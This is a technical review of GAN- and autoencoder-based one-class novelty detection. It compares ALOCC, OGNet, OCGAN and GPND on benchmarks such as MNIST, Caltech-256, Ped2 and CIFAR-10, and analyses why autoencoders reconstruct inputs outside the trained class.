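Sabokrou and colleagues recommend D(R(X)), because they expect R to treat the two kinds of input differently. R has learned to remove noise from in-class images, so it should return a new in-class image in a cleaner form. It has never trained on anything else, so it should garble an out-of-class image, "as a side effect". D would then find the two kinds easier to separate after R than before. In symbols, the claim is that in most cases

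D(R(in)) − D(R(out)) > D(in) − D(out)

where "in" and "out" stand for an in-class and an out-of-class image. Their illustration is a model trained on the digit 1. Sixes and sevens come out of it badly distorted, and on 20 in-class and 20 out-of-class digits the scores overlap less with R than without it. The digit 1 is a favourable example, though. A network that has only ever drawn single strokes has had little practice with loops and corners.

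### Results on photographs, video and digits

The photographs came from Caltech-256, a collection of 256 object categories plus a "clutter" category of assorted images. Sabokrou and colleagues took up to 150 images from each of one, three or five categories as in-class, and an equal number of clutter images as out-of-class. The strongest competitor was R-graph, which You, Robinson and Vidal (2017), in *Provable Self-Representation Based Outlier Detection in a Union of Subspaces*, had introduced the year before. The AUROCs were:

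| In-class categories | R-graph | ALOCC, D(X) | ALOCC, D(R(X)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.948 | 0.932 | 0.942 |
| Three | 0.929 | 0.930 | 0.938 |
| Five | 0.913 | 0.913 | 0.923 |

ALOCC is slightly behind R-graph with one category and slightly ahead with three or five. Passing the image through R adds about 0.01 each time. Sabokrou and colleagues say that changing the size and order of some layers improved their results by 0.02 to 0.04, which is more than any difference between ALOCC and R-graph in the table.

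ALOCC also had the advantage of clean training data. The competing scores came from You and colleagues' experiments, in which R-graph received a single unlabelled collection where half the images were clutter. R-graph describes each image as a combination of a few others. In-class images tend to combine only with one another, while outliers draw on both kinds, so a random walk along these links leaves the outliers and does not return. R-graph identifies the outliers as the images that the walk stops visiting.

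R-graph had a different advantage. It worked on 4,096 features from VGG, a large network already trained on ImageNet photographs, rather than on raw pixels, whereas ALOCC learned only from images of the target class. Since ALOCC had the benefit of clean data and R-graph had pretrained features, the near-tie in the table is weak evidence of which is the better detector. ALOCC's larger wins are even weaker evidence. With five categories, for example, it beat a method based on low-rank representation by 0.923 to 0.337, but that method was designed for data with a simpler structure and ranked clutter as more familiar than the in-class images.

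Sabokrou and colleagues also tested ALOCC on Ped2, a set of video recordings of pedestrians. They cut each frame into patches of 30 by 30 pixels and flagged a frame if any patch looked abnormal. The equal error rate was 13% with D(R(X)) and 16% with D(X). An earlier Sabokrou method, which used the sparsity and reconstruction error of an autoencoder, had reached 15%. The best competing method reached 9%, but it also used motion, while ALOCC used still patches. Flagging whole frames is a hard test for any patch detector because a single false alarm is enough to flag a normal frame. A frame of 240 by 360 pixels contains 96 such patches side by side, so if each had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, the detector would flag about 9% of normal frames.

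On the MNIST digits, they trained on one digit at a time and varied the share of other digits in the test set from 10% to 50%. The F1 scores, as *Generative Probabilistic Novelty Detection with Adversarial Autoencoders* (2018) lists them, were:

| Share of outliers | D(R(X)) | D(X) | Local outlier factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| 20% | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| 30% | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
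| 40% | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| 50% | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.55 |

ALOCC clearly holds up better than the local outlier factor as outliers become more common. An F1 score for finding outliers would normally rise as outliers became more common. The scores here fall, which suggests that they measure how well the detector finds in-class digits. If so, a detector that accepts everything would score 0.95 at 10% outliers, better than D(X), and 0.67 at 50%, so the top row is weak evidence of detection and the lower rows are more informative.

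The MNIST test has a more serious problem. According to *Generative Probabilistic Novelty Detection with Adversarial Autoencoders*, ALOCC's scores come from a protocol without separate training and test sets, so the networks were tested on in-class digits they had already trained on. This makes the test too easy, because a detector could do well just by memorising its training digits. Researchers still use the scores as a baseline, and *Beyond the Known* (2024) reports them beside its own.

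### What the training rewards

ALOCC could perform well even if the explanation for its results were wrong, so the claim that R distorts out-of-class inputs needs to be examined separately.

The argument that R cannot rebuild novel inputs because it "was not trained on the novelty concept" relies on an assumption Japkowicz made about autoencoders in the 1990s. It has the same gap here, because training on cats does not penalize R for rebuilding dogs well. Adding noise keeps R from just copying its input, but an R that removed noise from any photograph would also do well on the training loss, and it would rebuild dogs as faithfully as cats.

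The discriminator has a different problem. D learns to separate real in-class images from rebuilt in-class images, and nobody ever shows it an out-of-class image. Suppose an image x has density p(x) among the real training images and density r(x) among the rebuilt ones. Its contribution to D's objective is

p(x) log D(x) + r(x) log(1 − D(x))

which is largest when D(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + r(x)). An image three times as common among the real ones as among the rebuilt ones should get 0.75. If R becomes so good that the two distributions match, every in-class image gets 0.5, whether real or rebuilt. And for a dog, which has essentially no density in either distribution, the contribution is zero whatever D outputs. The objective leaves D's verdict on dogs open, and the value that comes out depends on how the network happens to extrapolate.

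Ngo, Winarto and colleagues demonstrated this in *Fence GAN* (2019) for an ordinary GAN with points in a plane. They drew the real points from a bell-shaped cloud and trained until the generated points were indistinguishable from them, but the discriminator's boundary did not surround the cloud. To fix this, they changed the generator's target so that it places points where the discriminator's output has a chosen intermediate value. The generated points then form a ring around the data, and the discriminator learns to reject what lies outside.

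Another problem with ALOCC's preferred rule, D(R(X)), is that D is trained to output 0 for everything R produces. At test time, the rule passes every input through R and treats a high output from D as a sign that the input is in-class. If D becomes too strong relative to R during training, it will score rebuilt cats near 0, so rebuilt dogs can't score much lower. If R becomes too strong, rebuilt cats score about 0.5 and the score for rebuilt dogs is unpredictable.

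D(R(X)) plausibly works because D receives many blurred and broken reconstructions early in training and learns to give them low scores. If R later reconstructs an out-of-class image badly, D may give that reconstruction a low score too. This would work only while D still responds to such flaws, so it would matter a great deal when training stops.

When training stops matters. Sabokrou and colleagues call the timing "very critical" and write that too much training confuses R. Salehi and colleagues describe a similar danger for D, which can become unreliable once the rebuilt images look real. In *Old is Gold*, Zaheer, Lee and colleagues (2020) tracked a detector of ALOCC's design on Ped2 after each epoch (one pass through the training data). Its AUROC was sometimes high but changed substantially even between consecutive epochs.

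Measuring AUROC requires out-of-class examples, so someone with only in-class data cannot see these swings. The stopping rule in the ALOCC paper uses only in-class reconstruction error, which can be low whether the detector performs well or badly at that epoch.

### The comparison with a plain autoencoder

Sabokrou and colleagues compared D(X) with D(R(X)), but not with R's reconstruction error, the simplest score their system could produce. If R really garbles out-of-class images, that error should be high for those images, and a discriminator would be unnecessary.

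The nearest thing to this test is a comparison in the OCGAN paper. Perera and colleagues put ALOCC next to a plain convolutional autoencoder that uses reconstruction error as its score. They trained on 80% of the images in one class and tested on the remaining 20%, together with an equal number of images from other classes. Besides MNIST, they used Fashion-MNIST, which consists of small greyscale pictures of clothing, and COIL-100, which has 72 photographs of each of 100 objects on a turntable. The AUROCs were:

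| Dataset | ALOCC, D(X) | ALOCC, D(R(X)) | Plain autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.899 |
| COIL-100 | 0.686 | 0.809 | 0.949 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.601 | 0.753 | 0.908 |

The plain autoencoder performs best on all three datasets, by a wide margin on two. COIL-100 should have been easy, since all the photographs of an object look similar.

ALOCC's MNIST entries, 0.88 and 0.82, are exactly the F1 scores in its original paper at 50% outliers, and they have two decimals where nearly everything else in the comparison has three. Perera and colleagues may have copied them instead of running ALOCC again, in which case the MNIST row compares an F1 score with an AUROC. The ALOCC paper has no matching numbers for the other two rows, so those are presumably new runs. But Perera and colleagues do not say how they trained ALOCC or when they stopped, and a detector whose performance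 swings between epochs can easily look worse when someone else trains it. COIL-100 also provided fewer than 60 training images per object, which is very few for adversarial training.

Even with these reservations, the comparison counts against ALOCC as a practical method, since its users would face the same uncertainty about when to stop training. It also supports part of the original claim, that passing an image through R helps D detect novelties. D(R(X)) beats D(X) by up to 0.15, and does so on every dataset, as it did in Sabokrou and colleagues' tests. But the table gives no reason to believe that D's score for the rebuilt image works better than measuring how much the image has changed.

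### Old is Gold: training the discriminator on bad reconstructions

Zaheer and colleagues kept ALOCC's two networks but trained the discriminator to tell good reconstructions from bad ones, rather than real images from reconstructed ones, because it has to judge reconstructions at test time. Bad reconstructions are hard to obtain without out-of-class images to reconstruct.

Their solution, OGNet, gets them from an earlier version of the generator. The first phase of training is the same as ALOCC's, with a generator G in the role of R. After the first epoch, OGNet saves a copy of the generator, G_old, which has seen every training image once and can rebuild them only roughly. Training then continues until G rebuilds them well.

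In the second phase, both generators stay fixed and only D trains, for 75 iterations. It receives four kinds of image:

- Real in-class images, labelled good.
- Reconstructions of in-class images by the finished G, also labelled good.
- Reconstructions of in-class images by G_old, labelled bad.
- "Pseudo-anomalies", also labelled bad. To make one, OGNet rebuilds two different training images with G_old, averages them pixel by pixel, and passes the blend through the finished G.

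The pseudo-anomalies substitute for the out-of-class images that D will receive later. For instance, a blended image of two people has shadows and outlines unlike those of any single person, and passing it through G gives D an example of the finished generator's output for an unfamiliar shape. In OGNet, a high output from D means "anomalous", the reverse of ALOCC's convention, so the detector rejects an input if D(G(X)) exceeds its threshold.

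This removes the conflict in ALOCC's second rule. A rebuilt in-class image now counts as good both in training and at test time, and D no longer has to tell it from a real one. The second phase also has no adversarial training that could drive D's output towards 0.5.

On Ped2, OGNet reached an AUROC of 98.1%, up from 92.9% for Zaheer and colleagues' own version of ALOCC. Its equal error rate was 7%, against ALOCC's published 13%, although Zaheer and colleagues used larger patches and discarded those without motion. On Caltech-256, OGNet's AUROCs with one, three and five categories were 98.2%, 97.7% and 98.1%, compared with 94.2%, 93.8% and 92.3% for ALOCC. The F1 scores changed less, rising only from 91.3% to 91.5% with three categories. The Caltech protocol came from earlier work on mixed data, so the in-class half of the test may again have consisted of training images.

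Zaheer and colleagues also removed parts of the second phase to see which mattered on Ped2:

| Training images for D in phase two | AUROC |
|---|---|
| No second phase | 92.9% |
| Without pseudo-anomalies | 95.1% |
| Without G_old's reconstructions | 95.9% |
| Blends not passed through G | 88.5% |
| Everything | 98.1% |

In the fourth row, training D on the raw blends made the detector worse than it was with no second phase. Presumably D learned to recognise raw blends, which it never receives at test time because every test image passes through G first. The third row is harder to explain, because leaving out G_old's reconstructions lowered performance by 2.2 points, although in the standard setting they carry a weight of only 0.001 among the bad examples, compared with 0.999 for the pseudo-anomalies. Either the weights were different in this test or some of the variation between rows is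 noise.

The second phase also made performance much steadier. On Ped2, D converged to similar AUROCs from many different starting epochs, and further iterations did not reduce performance. The choice of early epoch for G_old made little difference, and an average of all earlier generators worked about as well. Zaheer and colleagues ended the first phase after 20 to 30 epochs because the ALOCC-style baseline peaked in that range, so the headline results rely somewhat on hindsight.

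In the OGNet paper's images of G's output, the trained generator rebuilt out-of-class inputs noticeably well on both Caltech-256 and Ped2, which contradicts ALOCC's central claim. OGNet can still detect these inputs because D has learned to detect subtler flaws, but this works only if the flaws in a rebuilt car or bicycle resemble those in a rebuilt blend of two pedestrians. Like any classifier trained on invented negatives, OGNet depends on how well those negatives match real anomalies.

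## OCGAN, 2019: making every latent code produce the trained class

ALOCC was supposed to distort out-of-class images as a side effect of learning to clean up in-class ones. In OCGAN, Perera and colleagues made reconstructing out-of-class images badly an explicit aim of training.

They started from an experiment with the digit 8. They trained an autoencoder on images of 8 alone and then gave it other digits. It rebuilt 1s, 5s, 6s and 9s well, so a detector based on reconstruction error would have accepted them. (This list comes from the caption of their illustration. Their text names 1, 3, 6 and 7.)

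This problem is worse for some classes than for others. In the one-versus-rest test on MNIST, a denoising autoencoder trained on the digit 1 had an AUROC of 0.999, while one trained on the digit 8 had 0.740. Perera and colleagues attribute the difference to the complexity of the shape, since a latent space that can describe the loops and crossing of an 8 can also describe many simpler digits. *Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2023) reports a related effect in a different kind of one-class model. Models trained on one digit sometimes generated images of other digits, which suggests that a small set of elementary features is enough to build most digits.

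### The path between two 8s

Perera and colleagues also looked at where in the latent space the other digits come from. They encoded two different images of 8 and decoded points along the path between the two codes. The path began and ended with an 8, but some of the points in between decoded to something like a 1. You can picture the loops of an 8 getting narrower until only a vertical stroke is left.

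Ordinary autoencoder training doesn't prevent this, because the reconstruction loss constrains only the codes of the training images, not the codes between them. The MNIST training set has about 6,000 images of each digit, which makes about 18 million pairs per digit, with many possible paths between the members of each pair. At test time, the encoder can map a real 1 to one of these unconstrained codes, and the decoder then returns a good copy of it.

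Perera and colleagues concluded that a latent space for novelty detection must represent in-class images well and out-of-class images badly. They knew of no earlier work that had addressed the second requirement. They proposed training the decoder until every point in the latent space decodes to an in-class image. An OCGAN trained on 8s should then turn any input, including a 1, into an 8, and the difference between the 1 and the 8 would produce a large reconstruction error.

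### The parts of OCGAN

OCGAN consists of a denoising autoencoder and three other networks that are used to train it.

**A bounded latent space.** The encoder ends with tanh, which maps any number into the range between −1 and 1, because checking every code would be hopeless if codes could be arbitrarily large. If a code has d numbers, the latent space is the cube (−1, 1)^d. The PCA detector for two sensors had no such limit, so it could reconstruct the pair (100, 100) perfectly even though it was far from the training data. If a bounded code had restricted the reconstructions to pairs between (−5, −5) and (5, 5), the squared error on (100, 100) would have been at least 2 × 95², or 18,050.

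The autoencoder has the usual denoising loss, with noise n added to each image x:

l_MSE = ‖x − De(En(x + n))‖²

**A latent discriminator.** The codes of the training images might occupy only a small part of the cube. Perera and colleagues want them to fill it evenly, so they train a discriminator D_l to distinguish these codes from random points s drawn uniformly from the cube. Its loss is

l_latent = −( E[log D_l(s)] + E[log(1 − D_l(En(x + n)))] )

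D_l is trained to lower this loss and the encoder to raise it. If the encoder puts all its codes in one corner of the latent space, D_l can easily tell them from random points. The encoder does best when its codes are spread so evenly that D_l does no better than chance.

**A visual discriminator.** Evenly spread codes do not guarantee good images, because the decoder could still produce a 1 from a code that lies between two training codes. A second discriminator, D_v, compares real training images with images that the decoder makes from random codes:

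l_visual = −( E[log D_v(x)] + E[log(1 − D_v(De(s)))] )

This is an ordinary GAN with the decoder as its generator. The loss trains the decoder to produce realistic in-class images from codes that don't belong to any training image. (The equation in the OCGAN paper swaps the two labels, which makes no difference as long as training is consistent.)

With these parts in place, most but not all random codes gave plausible images. A network trained on the digit 9, for example, still produced an image that looked more like a 0. Random sampling finds such codes only by luck. Perera and colleagues considered using fewer latent dimensions, which would leave less space to check, but the code would then hold less detail and in-class images would be reconstructed less accurately. OCGAN instead uses a classifier to look for bad codes.

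OCGAN searches for latent codes that decode to out-of-class images, a step called informative-negative mining. A classifier C learns to separate reconstructions of in-class images from images decoded from random codes. The search starts from a random code and takes five small steps, each in the direction that raises C's out-of-class score for the decoded image. In one example, an image that started as a 2 ended up looking like a 7. The decoder then trains on the codes the search finds, so that they too produce in-class images.

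Like the discriminator in ALOCC, C is trained without any out-of-class images. Its mistakes matter less here because it only chooses training codes. If the search barely changes an image, the decoder trains on another ordinary code. C also takes no part in the adversarial game, so it does not need to be balanced against the decoder and can be a strong network. Its first layer has 64 channels, compared with 12 for D_v.

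Much of this design had already appeared a year earlier in GPND, the method introduced in *Generative Probabilistic Novelty Detection with Adversarial Autoencoders*. GPND also trained an autoencoder with one discriminator for codes and another for images decoded from random codes, as Perera and colleagues describe in their 2021 survey. But it matched its codes to a Gaussian, which is unbounded, so an unusual input could receive a code far outside the region that random draws normally reach, where the decoder's output was hardly checked during training. OCGAN prevents this by bounding its codes with a tanh.

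### One training iteration

Suppose the trained class is the digit 9. One iteration of OCGAN's training goes as follows:

1. Add noise to a batch of 9s and encode them, which gives the codes z₁. Draw a batch of random codes z₂ from the cube. Decode both, and train C to output 1 for the images from z₁ and 0 for the images from z₂.
2. Train D_l to output 0 for z₁ and 1 for z₂. Train D_v to output 1 for the original 9s and 0 for the images decoded from z₂.
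3. Keep all the networks fixed and change z₂ itself, with five gradient steps towards codes whose images C rejects.
4. Keep D_l, D_v and C fixed, and train the encoder and decoder. The encoder should make D_l mistake z₁ for random codes, and the decoder should make D_v accept the images from the changed z₂ as real. Both should also reduce the reconstruction error, which has a weight of 10 in the total loss.

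As an example of step 4, suppose one of the changed codes decodes to an image of a 0, and D_v outputs 0.1 for that image. This adds −log 0.1, or about 2.3, to the decoder's loss. If the decoder changes so that the same code produces a 9 for which D_v outputs 0.5, it adds only about 0.7.

The two discriminators train only on the random codes in step 2, because Perera and colleagues expected the weaker images from mined codes to hinder training. Mining begins only once the decoder produces reasonable images.

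Anyone reproducing OCGAN has to resolve a few contradictions. The paper's text gives the noise a variance of 0.2, but the printed algorithm uses a variance of 1. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, noise with a variance of 1 typically changes a pixel by as much as the difference between black and white. The example command that Perera, Nallapati and Xiang provide with their code uses 0.2, so the text is probably right.

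Step 3 has a similar problem. The printed algorithm computes the classifier's loss with label 1 (in-class), so reducing the loss would move the codes towards images that C accepts, the opposite of what the text describes. Yi's *Anomaly Detection OCGAN tensorflow*, an unofficial re-implementation, uses label 0, which agrees with the text.

It is also not completely clear which novelty score gave the published results. The whole argument for OCGAN is about mean squared error, which Yi uses as the score. But the authors' test script prints one AUROC for the squared error and three for discriminator outputs. Park, Jung and Teoh (2020) also write in *Discriminative Multi-level Reconstruction under Compact Latent Space for One-Class Novelty Detection* that OCGAN relies on its extra classifier to judge new inputs.

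### Results

Perera and colleagues used two test protocols. The first is the 80/20 split from their comparison with ALOCC, and the second keeps the dataset's own division into training and test images. They mix up which datasets go with which protocol in the text, so this report matches them using the table headings.

Under the 80/20 protocol, OCGAN's average AUROC was 0.977 on MNIST, 0.995 on COIL-100 and 0.924 on Fashion-MNIST, compared with 0.932, 0.968 and 0.901 for GPND. The plain convolutional autoencoder that had outperformed ALOCC in the same comparison reached 0.908 on Fashion-MNIST, so OCGAN's additional components raised AUROC by 0.016 on that dataset.

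The second protocol allowed comparison with more methods, including Deep SVDD and kernel density estimation. The former learns features that lie close to a central point instead of rebuilding images. The latter estimates the density of the training data by placing a small bump on every example.

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel density estimation | 0.8143 | 0.6097 |
| Denoising autoencoder | 0.8766 | 0.5358 |
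| AnoGAN | 0.9127 | 0.6179 |
| Deep SVDD | 0.9480 | 0.6481 |
| One-class support vector machine | 0.9513 | 0.5856 |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.9696 | 0.5833 |
| OCGAN | 0.9750 | 0.6566 |

OCGAN has the highest average on both datasets. On MNIST it is best or tied for best on eight of the ten digits, not nine as stated in the paper's text.

On the digit 8, OCGAN reached 0.939, compared with 0.740 for the denoising autoencoder. This is still OCGAN's weakest digit, and Deep SVDD gets the same score without reconstructing anything. A variational autoencoder (VAE), a standard network five years older than OCGAN, gets 0.923, so it achieves most of the same improvement. This makes sense because a VAE already has part of the property OCGAN is designed to have. Its decoder trains on randomly drawn codes, so training covers more of the codes between those of the training images.

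Perera and colleagues also measured what each part contributes on MNIST:

| Version | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Autoencoder alone | 0.957 |
| With latent discriminator | 0.959 |
| With both discriminators | 0.971 |
| With both discriminators and classifier | 0.975 |

The visual discriminator accounts for 0.012 of the total gain of 0.018. This fits the theory, since this discriminator is the part that directly constrains what the decoder can produce from codes between those of the training images. The latent discriminator adds only 0.002.

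The autoencoder alone, in the first row, already scores 0.957, surprisingly far above the 0.8766 of the denoising autoencoder in the larger comparison, which used the same dataset and apparently the same protocol. The paper does not explain this difference of 0.08, which is more than four times the combined effect of both discriminators and the classifier. The two autoencoders may differ in architecture, in the tanh at the end of the encoder or in how carefully they were tuned. OCGAN's advantage over an autoencoder therefore depends heavily on which autoencoder it is compared with.

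The smaller steps could also be partly noise, as the table gives one number per version and no spread between runs. Yi's re-implementation provides a rough check on the effect of mining. It averages 0.960 over the ten digits with mining and 0.948 without, and mining helped on eight of the ten. This gain is in the same direction as the published one and about three times as large. But Yi ran each digit only once and used a different network with almost no input noise, and Yi's full OCGAN scores about the same as the original paper's plain autoencoder.

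Perera and colleagues chose the final model with the lowest reconstruction error on held-out in-class images, and set the learning rate and the size of the latent space in the same way. This method requires no out-of-class examples, so a real user could apply it too. But it measures only the first of their two requirements, so a network that reconstructed every possible image perfectly would be selected even though it would be useless as a detector.

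### What the argument guarantees

In their 2021 survey, Perera and colleagues write that once training converges, every latent code is "guaranteed" to produce an image from the trained class, so the reconstruction error for other images becomes high. Other descriptions are more cautious. Salehi and colleagues write that the outputs should resemble the normal class "entirely or at least roughly", and *ARAE* (2020) describes OCGAN as trying to force the codes to spread evenly.

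Even if the guarantee about codes held, the conclusion about errors would need one more assumption. Let S be the set of all images that the decoder can produce from codes in the cube. The tanh ensures that the code of any input x lies in the cube, so its reconstruction De(En(x)) is one of the images in S. It cannot be closer to x than the closest image in S is. Therefore

‖x − De(En(x))‖² ≥ dist(x, S)²

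where dist(x, S) is the distance from x to the closest image in S.

OCGAN's bound holds however the encoder behaves on inputs it never trained on, because the encoder does not appear on the right-hand side. This is an advantage over ALOCC, which has no comparable guarantee because its score for an out-of-class image depends on how a discriminator extrapolates.

With a threshold t, the detector always rejects x if dist(x, S)² is greater than t. If it is smaller, whether the detector rejects x depends on which code the encoder outputs.

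Suppose an OCGAN is trained on 9s, with pixel values from 0 to 1 and a squared-error threshold of 15 (the numbers here are invented). Some handwritten 7s have a hook on the left that almost closes into a loop, so one might differ from some 9 in only 10 pixels, each black in one image and white in the other. The squared error would then be 10, and the detector would accept the 7 if the encoder picked the code of that 9. A 0 that differs from every 9 in at least 40 such pixels has a squared error of at least 40, so the detector rejects it whichever code the encoder picks.

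Better training would not solve the problem with the 7, because the 9 next to it is a valid 9, and a decoder that can produce every kind of 9 should be able to produce it. The unstated assumption is that out-of-class images are far from every in-class image in pixel distance. This is mostly true for a 1 and an 8, but for a 7 and a 9 it is true of only some pairs.

The threshold t also depends on S, because the same inequality applies to in-class images. If the decoder cannot produce 9s with a curved tail, real ones will have large errors, and the user has to raise t to avoid rejecting them. Shrinking S therefore helps only if it removes out-of-class images faster than in-class ones.

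Park and colleagues argue that OCGAN's tanh can cause this kind of loss. The function is nearly flat for large inputs: tanh(3) is 0.995 and tanh(5) is 0.9999. Two in-class images that differ clearly before this step can therefore receive almost the same code, and the decoder returns nearly the same blurred image for both. The latent discriminator counteracts this to some extent, since codes piled up near the edge of the cube are easy to tell from random ones. Park and colleagues dropped the tanh and relied on the latent discriminator alone to keep codes inside the cube. In their model, the codes of out-of-class test images also ended up inside the cube, although nothing forced them to.

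### Filling a cube with many dimensions

So far we have applied the inequality to a decoder that produces only in-class images. A real decoder maps some latent codes to out-of-class images, and very few such codes are enough to harm novelty detection.

The visual discriminator's loss is an average over random codes, so if one code in a thousand decodes to a 1 in a network trained on 8s, the loss hardly changes. At test time, however, the encoder computes the code from the input, and it may well map every 1 to that thousandth of the cube. One good copy of x anywhere in S reduces dist(x, S) to zero. Mining is a sensible response, but five small steps from a random starting point search only the neighbourhood of that point.

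The number of neighbourhoods grows quickly with dimension. The example command in the authors' code uses 16 latent dimensions for MNIST. Cutting each dimension in half divides the cube into 2¹⁶ = 65,536 boxes. The 6,000 training images of one digit can occupy at most 9% of them, with one image per box. Yi's version has 288 latent dimensions, which gives about 5 × 10⁸⁶ boxes, but training it on one digit draws only a few million random codes.

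A decoder is a smooth function, so if one code gives a good 9, the codes around it probably do too. Training therefore does not have to visit every box, which makes the problem somewhat less severe.

But smoothness also causes a problem that more sampling cannot remove. The cube is connected, so a continuous decoder turns it into a connected set of images. If the trained class consists of separate kinds, the decoder has to produce something in between. For example, some people write a 7 with a crossbar and some without, and any path from one code to the other passes through 7s with a faint or partial bar, which are harmless. With a more varied class, the images in between may belong to no class or to the wrong one. Training can make the transition abrupt, so that few codes fall in it, but cannot remove it. The path between two 8s is easier to repair because there are enough intermediate shapes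 that are also 8s.

### Photographs

The results on CIFAR-10 are much weaker for every method. OCGAN's average AUROC of 0.6566 means it ranks about one in three pairs of normal and novel images the wrong way round. It misorders about half as many pairs as Deep SVDD on MNIST (2.5% against 5.2%), but only about 2% fewer on CIFAR-10 (34.3% against 35.2%). Perera and colleagues call the two CIFAR-10 results comparable.

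Results vary widely between classes, which the averages don't show. OCGAN beats Deep SVDD on six classes, including planes (0.757 against 0.617) and ships (0.820 against 0.759). It loses on the other four, and by a lot on trucks (0.554 against 0.731) and cars (0.531 against 0.659), where it is barely better than guessing. OCGAN improves on the denoising autoencoder, which scored 0.378 on trucks, so it usually rebuilt images of other classes better than trucks.

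Perera and colleagues attribute the weak results on CIFAR-10 to its photographs, which show objects in many positions and very different settings. The objects in the other three datasets are aligned and have no background.

The decoder-range inequality helps explain why this hurts. To reconstruct ships, the decoder must be able to produce open sea, harbours, grey skies and blue skies, with a boat of any colour somewhere in the picture. S must therefore be large even if training succeeds completely, and many photographs of other things will lie close to it. For example, a photograph of a plane in a clear sky may match a ship picture with a similar background in most pixels. A ship in front of a crowded harbour has more detail than a small code can hold, so its reconstruction error may well be larger than the plane's, even though the network was trained on ships.

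For the same reason, even a perfect OCGAN would make mistakes when detecting ships. With an ideal decoder and an encoder that always found the closest image, the score would be the squared pixel distance from the input to the nearest possible picture of a ship. That distance mostly reflects colour and layout. Consistent with this, kernel density estimation, which does not represent objects, gets 0.6097 on CIFAR-10 and beats both the denoising and the variational autoencoder.

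Later papers criticized OCGAN's anomaly score more than its latent space. Park and colleagues write that OCGAN's sampling technique is not enough to make it excel on CIFAR-10, and they replace pixel distance with distance between discriminator features. *OAAE* (2021) argues that reconstruction error becomes less suitable as images get more complicated. It uses a score based on how the latent code changes, and reports much higher AUROCs than OCGAN on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. OAAE also trains with class labels within the normal data, which OCGAN does not have, so its anomaly score is only one possible reason for the improvement.

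Perera and colleagues concluded that OCGAN is effective "especially when a single concept is present in images", as in COIL-100, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and left natural images with more complex structure to future work. Two years later, their survey still listed such images as an open problem for the field. One-class methods did very well on simple datasets but failed to generalise to CIFAR-10, which researchers in multi-class classification no longer considered difficult.

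## Why autoencoders reconstruct what they never saw, and the repairs tried, 2018 to 2025

OCGAN began with an autoencoder trained only on 8s that also rebuilt other digits well. Yoon, Noh and Park (2021), in *Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints*, call this "outlier reconstruction". In their example, an autoencoder trained on all ten MNIST digits rebuilt plain black images, characters from foreign alphabets and fragments of digits, but failed on a picture of a shirt.

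The failure has more than one cause, and a repair for one cause can leave the others alone.

### Extrapolation

A linear autoencoder, whose encoder and decoder are each a single matrix, is the easiest case to analyse. Bouman and Heskes revisit a 1988 analysis by Bourlard and Kamp to show that such a network perfectly reconstructs some inputs that lie arbitrarily far from its training data.

Suppose each input is a row of n numbers, centred so that the training data average zero, and the code has d numbers, with d smaller than n. PCA keeps d directions of unit length at right angles to each other. Put them in the columns of a matrix V, so that VᵀV is the identity matrix. Encoding x gives xV, and decoding multiplies the result by Vᵀ, so the reconstruction is xVVᵀ. Every point a in the subspace that PCA keeps can be written as a = cVᵀ, where c is some list of d numbers. Its reconstruction is

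aVVᵀ = cVᵀVVᵀ = cVᵀ = a

The error is exactly zero, however large c is. A trained linear autoencoder may use different codes from PCA, with an encoder VC and a decoder C⁻¹Vᵀ for some invertible matrix C. But multiplying the encoder by the decoder cancels C and C⁻¹, so the proof still holds.

This is why the PCA detector for two sensors returned (100,100) unchanged. With a one-number code, it replaces both readings with their average. Suppose its training points are spread evenly along the line from (−5,−5) to (5,5). The nearest is 134 units from (100,100). The point (1,2) is less than one unit from the training data, but it comes back as (1.5,1.5), with a squared error of 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. The detector therefore ranks (1,2) as more novel than (100,100). More training data from the same segment would not help, because the detector already reconstructs every point on it perfectly.

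Modern autoencoders are nonlinear, but most use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Bouman and Heskes show that the same failure can occur with a single ReLU. Suppose the encoder computes h = max(0, x₁ + x₂ + 10) and the decoder sets both coordinates to (h − 10)/2. This network also reconstructs every training point perfectly. For (100,100), h is 210 and the output is (100,100). The ReLU stops the extrapolation only in the negative direction. For (−100,−100), h is 0 and the output is (−5,−5), a squared error of 18,050.

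A larger network has many such units, each switching on or off at some boundary. If you move away from the data in a straight line, you eventually cross the last boundary, and beyond it the network is a linear map plus a constant. It may then reconstruct distant inputs well if the encoder and decoder still match there, but in practice they may match only roughly. If the network returned every number 1% too small, (100,100) would come back as (99,99), with a squared error of 2, and the error would quadruple each time the distance doubled. A trained network can therefore stop reconstructing inputs well at some distance from the data.

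Bouman and Heskes trained small ReLU autoencoders on points in a plane to see how far beyond the data they would still reconstruct well. With 100 points from one Gaussian cloud, they found an area well outside the data where the reconstruction error was lower than in much of the area the data occupied. With points along a curve, such areas were larger. Networks of sigmoid units, which level off for large inputs, did not extrapolate beyond the ends of the cloud. However, deep networks of sigmoid units are hard to train, so autoencoders for images usually have ReLUs inside and a sigmoid only at the output. The output sigmoid keeps pixels between 0 and 1, so the network can't reproduce an image as remote as (100,100), but it may still reconstruct unfamiliar images within those limits well.

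### Scoring the code as well as the error

The autoencoder reconstructs the point (100,100) perfectly, but the point's code, measured along the line, is about 141, while the training codes run from −7 to 7. A detector that also scores the code can therefore detect it.

GPND, the predecessor of OCGAN described in *Generative Probabilistic Novelty Detection with Adversarial Autoencoders*, does this by estimating a density for the whole input. The images that a decoder can produce form a curved surface in the space of all images. For each test input x, GPND finds the reconstruction on that surface and computes how it would change if each number in the code changed slightly. This gives a flat approximation of the surface around the reconstruction. GPND then splits x into a part w∥ along this flat surface and a part w⊥ at right angles to it, and treats the two as independent:

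p(x) = p(w∥) · p(w⊥)

It calculates p(w∥) from the density of the training codes, corrected for how much the decoder stretches the latent space at that point. It calculates p(w⊥) from a histogram of how far training images lie from the surface, so this factor accounts for reconstruction error. In the example, (1,2) has a low p(w⊥), while (100,100) has a low p(w∥) because its code is about 35 standard deviations from the average training code.

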